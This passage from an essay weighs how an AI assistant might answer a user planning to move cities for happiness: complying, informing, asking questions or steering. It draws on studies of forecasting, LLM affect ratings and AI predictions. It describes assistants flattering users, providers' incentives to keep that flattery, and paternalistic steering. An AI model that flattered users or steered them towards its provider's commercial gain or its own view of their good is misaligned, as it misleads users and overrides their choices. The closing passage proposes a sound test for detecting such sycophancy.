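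Both studies also concern how satisfied people are now. When Powdthavee raised people's assigned income by one step out of ten, Claude's prediction rose by 0.15 points. Nobody gave those people more money to check whether the prediction was right, so it is an untested forecast. An assistant that changed the city in Ruth's profile would also produce an untested forecast.

*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry in a research competition to read people's emotions from their writing. Prompting a language model worked well for identifying how someone felt at the time of writing. A statistical model of the person's recent moods was better at forecasting how that feeling would soon change, and adding the text helped little. An assistant might therefore predict Ruth's feelings better from a few months of her mood ratings than from her account of why she wants to leave,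 though the competition covered only short-term changes, not how people feel after starting a new life.

Language models can also be inconsistent about how things would feel. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing small sums would feel. When the models rated each sum separately, eight of the nine main ones rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in a similar task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £2 or less at 76 per cent of the maximum and losses of the same size at 19 per cent. When two of the models rated all the sums together, most of this difference disappeared or reversed.

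The researchers asked for the models' own ratings, so the results don't show how well a model would predict a user's feelings. But they suggest that an assistant could make the move sound better or worse depending on whether it considers the new city alone or beside the old one. Comparing options directly can also mislead people, so neither approach is clearly right.

### Complying, informing, asking or steering

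If the assistant complies, Ruth gets her letter and her list of flats. She may have said "happier" as shorthand for getting away from a bullying manager or living near her sister, and she didn't ask for counselling. An assistant whose forecast is barely better than the average has little standing to question hers. But doing what someone asks doesn't always help them. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) base an account of AI assistance on Sen and Nussbaum's idea of capabilities. They criticise definitions that count any help towards a person's stated goal as assistance, because the goal may have little to do with the person's wellbeing or with the plans that matter to them.

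The assistant could write Ruth's letter and add what it knows. Students in California were no more satisfied with their lives than students in the Midwest. People who lose their jobs tend to remain less satisfied years later, so she may want to have a new job before leaving the old one. People who made the same move could tell her how they felt this week. London and Heidari count information among the resources that widen what a person can do, and Ruth loses nothing by ignoring it.

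This policy's weakness is that the facts may not fit Ruth. The California study didn't follow anyone who moved, and most of the unemployed Germans hadn't quit a job they hated. An assistant can also push Ruth without saying anything false, by listing only the studies that count against moving.

By asking questions, the assistant avoids guessing which facts are relevant. It can ask Ruth what an ordinary Tuesday there would look like, so that she thinks about work, shopping and friends as well as the weather, much as the diary exercise got football fans to think about more than the game. It can also ask whether she would still go if it made her no happier, which separates her forecast from her other reasons. If she would, there is no point in arguing about how happy she would be there.

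Questions take time, though, and someone who wants a letter may find them patronising. Reflection can also backfire, as it did for the students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster. A system might instead infer Ruth's reasons by watching what she does. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and inferred the reasons behind it, for example that someone wanted to learn but kept taking on other commitments. Its suggestions met people's underlying needs better than those of a comparison system and were just as useful in the short term. In a separate test, its inferences scored higher for depth than an existing method's but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3). A confident wrong guess about why Ruth is unhappy could do more harm than a tiresome question,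 and watching her also reduces her privacy.

An assistant that steers Ruth would dwell on the drawbacks, put off the letter, or present a month's trial as the obvious next step. The best argument for steering is that people often don't use good information when they have it, as the speed dates showed, and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study preferred the flatterer. If she is about to give up a good career for better weather, a push towards a trial might save her years of regret and would still leave her free to go.

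But the case for steering a user requires nearly everything that the case for overriding a patient did, above all a better forecast than the person's own, and we lack evidence that an assistant can make one. London and Heidari list unjustified paternalism among the ways a system meant to help can wrong someone. They also reject the assumption that everything in a life fits on one scale of value. An assistant makes that assumption if it steers Ruth towards whatever scores highest for happiness. The number of people using an assistant makes the problem worse. A friend who overrates job security misleads a few people, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in early 2025, and a model with the same bias would push all those in Ruth's position the same way.

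For Ruth, the reasonable course is to combine the milder policies. The assistant should write the letter, ask whether she has work lined up, and mention in a few sentences what people tend to get wrong about such moves. If she says she has thought about it, the assistant should move on to finding flats.

### When a prediction changes the choice

Even an assistant that only informs can influence Ruth by making a prediction. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people two boxes. One always held $1, and the other held either $3 or nothing. People could take both boxes or only the second. They told some participants that an AI had already predicted their choice and had put the $3 in the second box only if it expected them to leave the first. Since the contents could no longer change, taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

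In the larger of two experiments, 42 to 45 per cent of people gave up the certain dollar when they falsely believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15 per cent when a random device had filled the box. In another experiment, 31 per cent still gave up the dollar in the fifth round, after seeing the supposed prediction fail repeatedly. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions in imagined situations such as a job interview.

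In the game, the prediction decided what was in the box, so anyone who believed the AI was accurate had some reason to leave the dollar. Ruth's decision is different because a forecast that she will be happier in the new city doesn't add any reward for moving there. The experiments also used predictions of what people would choose, not how they would feel. They show that people may adjust their behaviour to a baseless prediction, but not how much a forecast of happiness would influence Ruth.

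The assistant can easily reduce the risk by asking for Ruth's own forecast before giving one, so that she doesn't simply adopt its number. It can also give a range, and it doesn't need to tell her which choice it expects her to make. If she writes her forecast down, she can also compare it with her feelings a year later.

### Stakes, reversibility and the provider's interest

An assistant doesn't need to question the forecast behind most requests. If someone asks for a funny film to cheer her up, the assistant should suggest one. A brief question is worth asking when the answer could affect years of someone's life, though one question may be enough.

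Whether Ruth can go back matters almost as much. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that moving makes her 10 points happier and a 40 per cent chance that it makes her 10 points less happy. If she can't return, she can expect to gain 10 point-years over five years (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50). If she can return after a bad first year and feel as she did before, she can expect to gain 26 (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10). The forecast is equally uncertain in both cases, but being able to return means a mistake makes her less happy for one year instead of five. An assistant can therefore often do more good by asking whether her employer would grant unpaid leave than by trying to improve her forecast.

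A trial has its own problems. A month in the sun feels like a holiday, and it ends before she has got used to the weather. She may also settle less well if she keeps the option of moving back, as people with reversible colostomies seemed to adapt less well than people with permanent ones.

An assistant should be more cautious about steering users because its provider has interests of its own. A company that earns a commission on flats gains if Ruth moves, and one that charges a subscription gains if she enjoys the conversation. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to curb flattery while it keeps people coming back. Ruth can't tell from a single reply whether the assistant has weighed her forecast or only repeated it.

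An outside tester could check whether an assistant simply agrees with users by sending it the same facts twice, once from a user who is sure she will be happier if she moves and once from a user who is sure she will be happier if she stays. If the assistant warmly agrees with both, it has added nothing to either forecast. The tester could repeat the test with and without a commission on the flats, and any difference between the replies would show whose interests the advice served.
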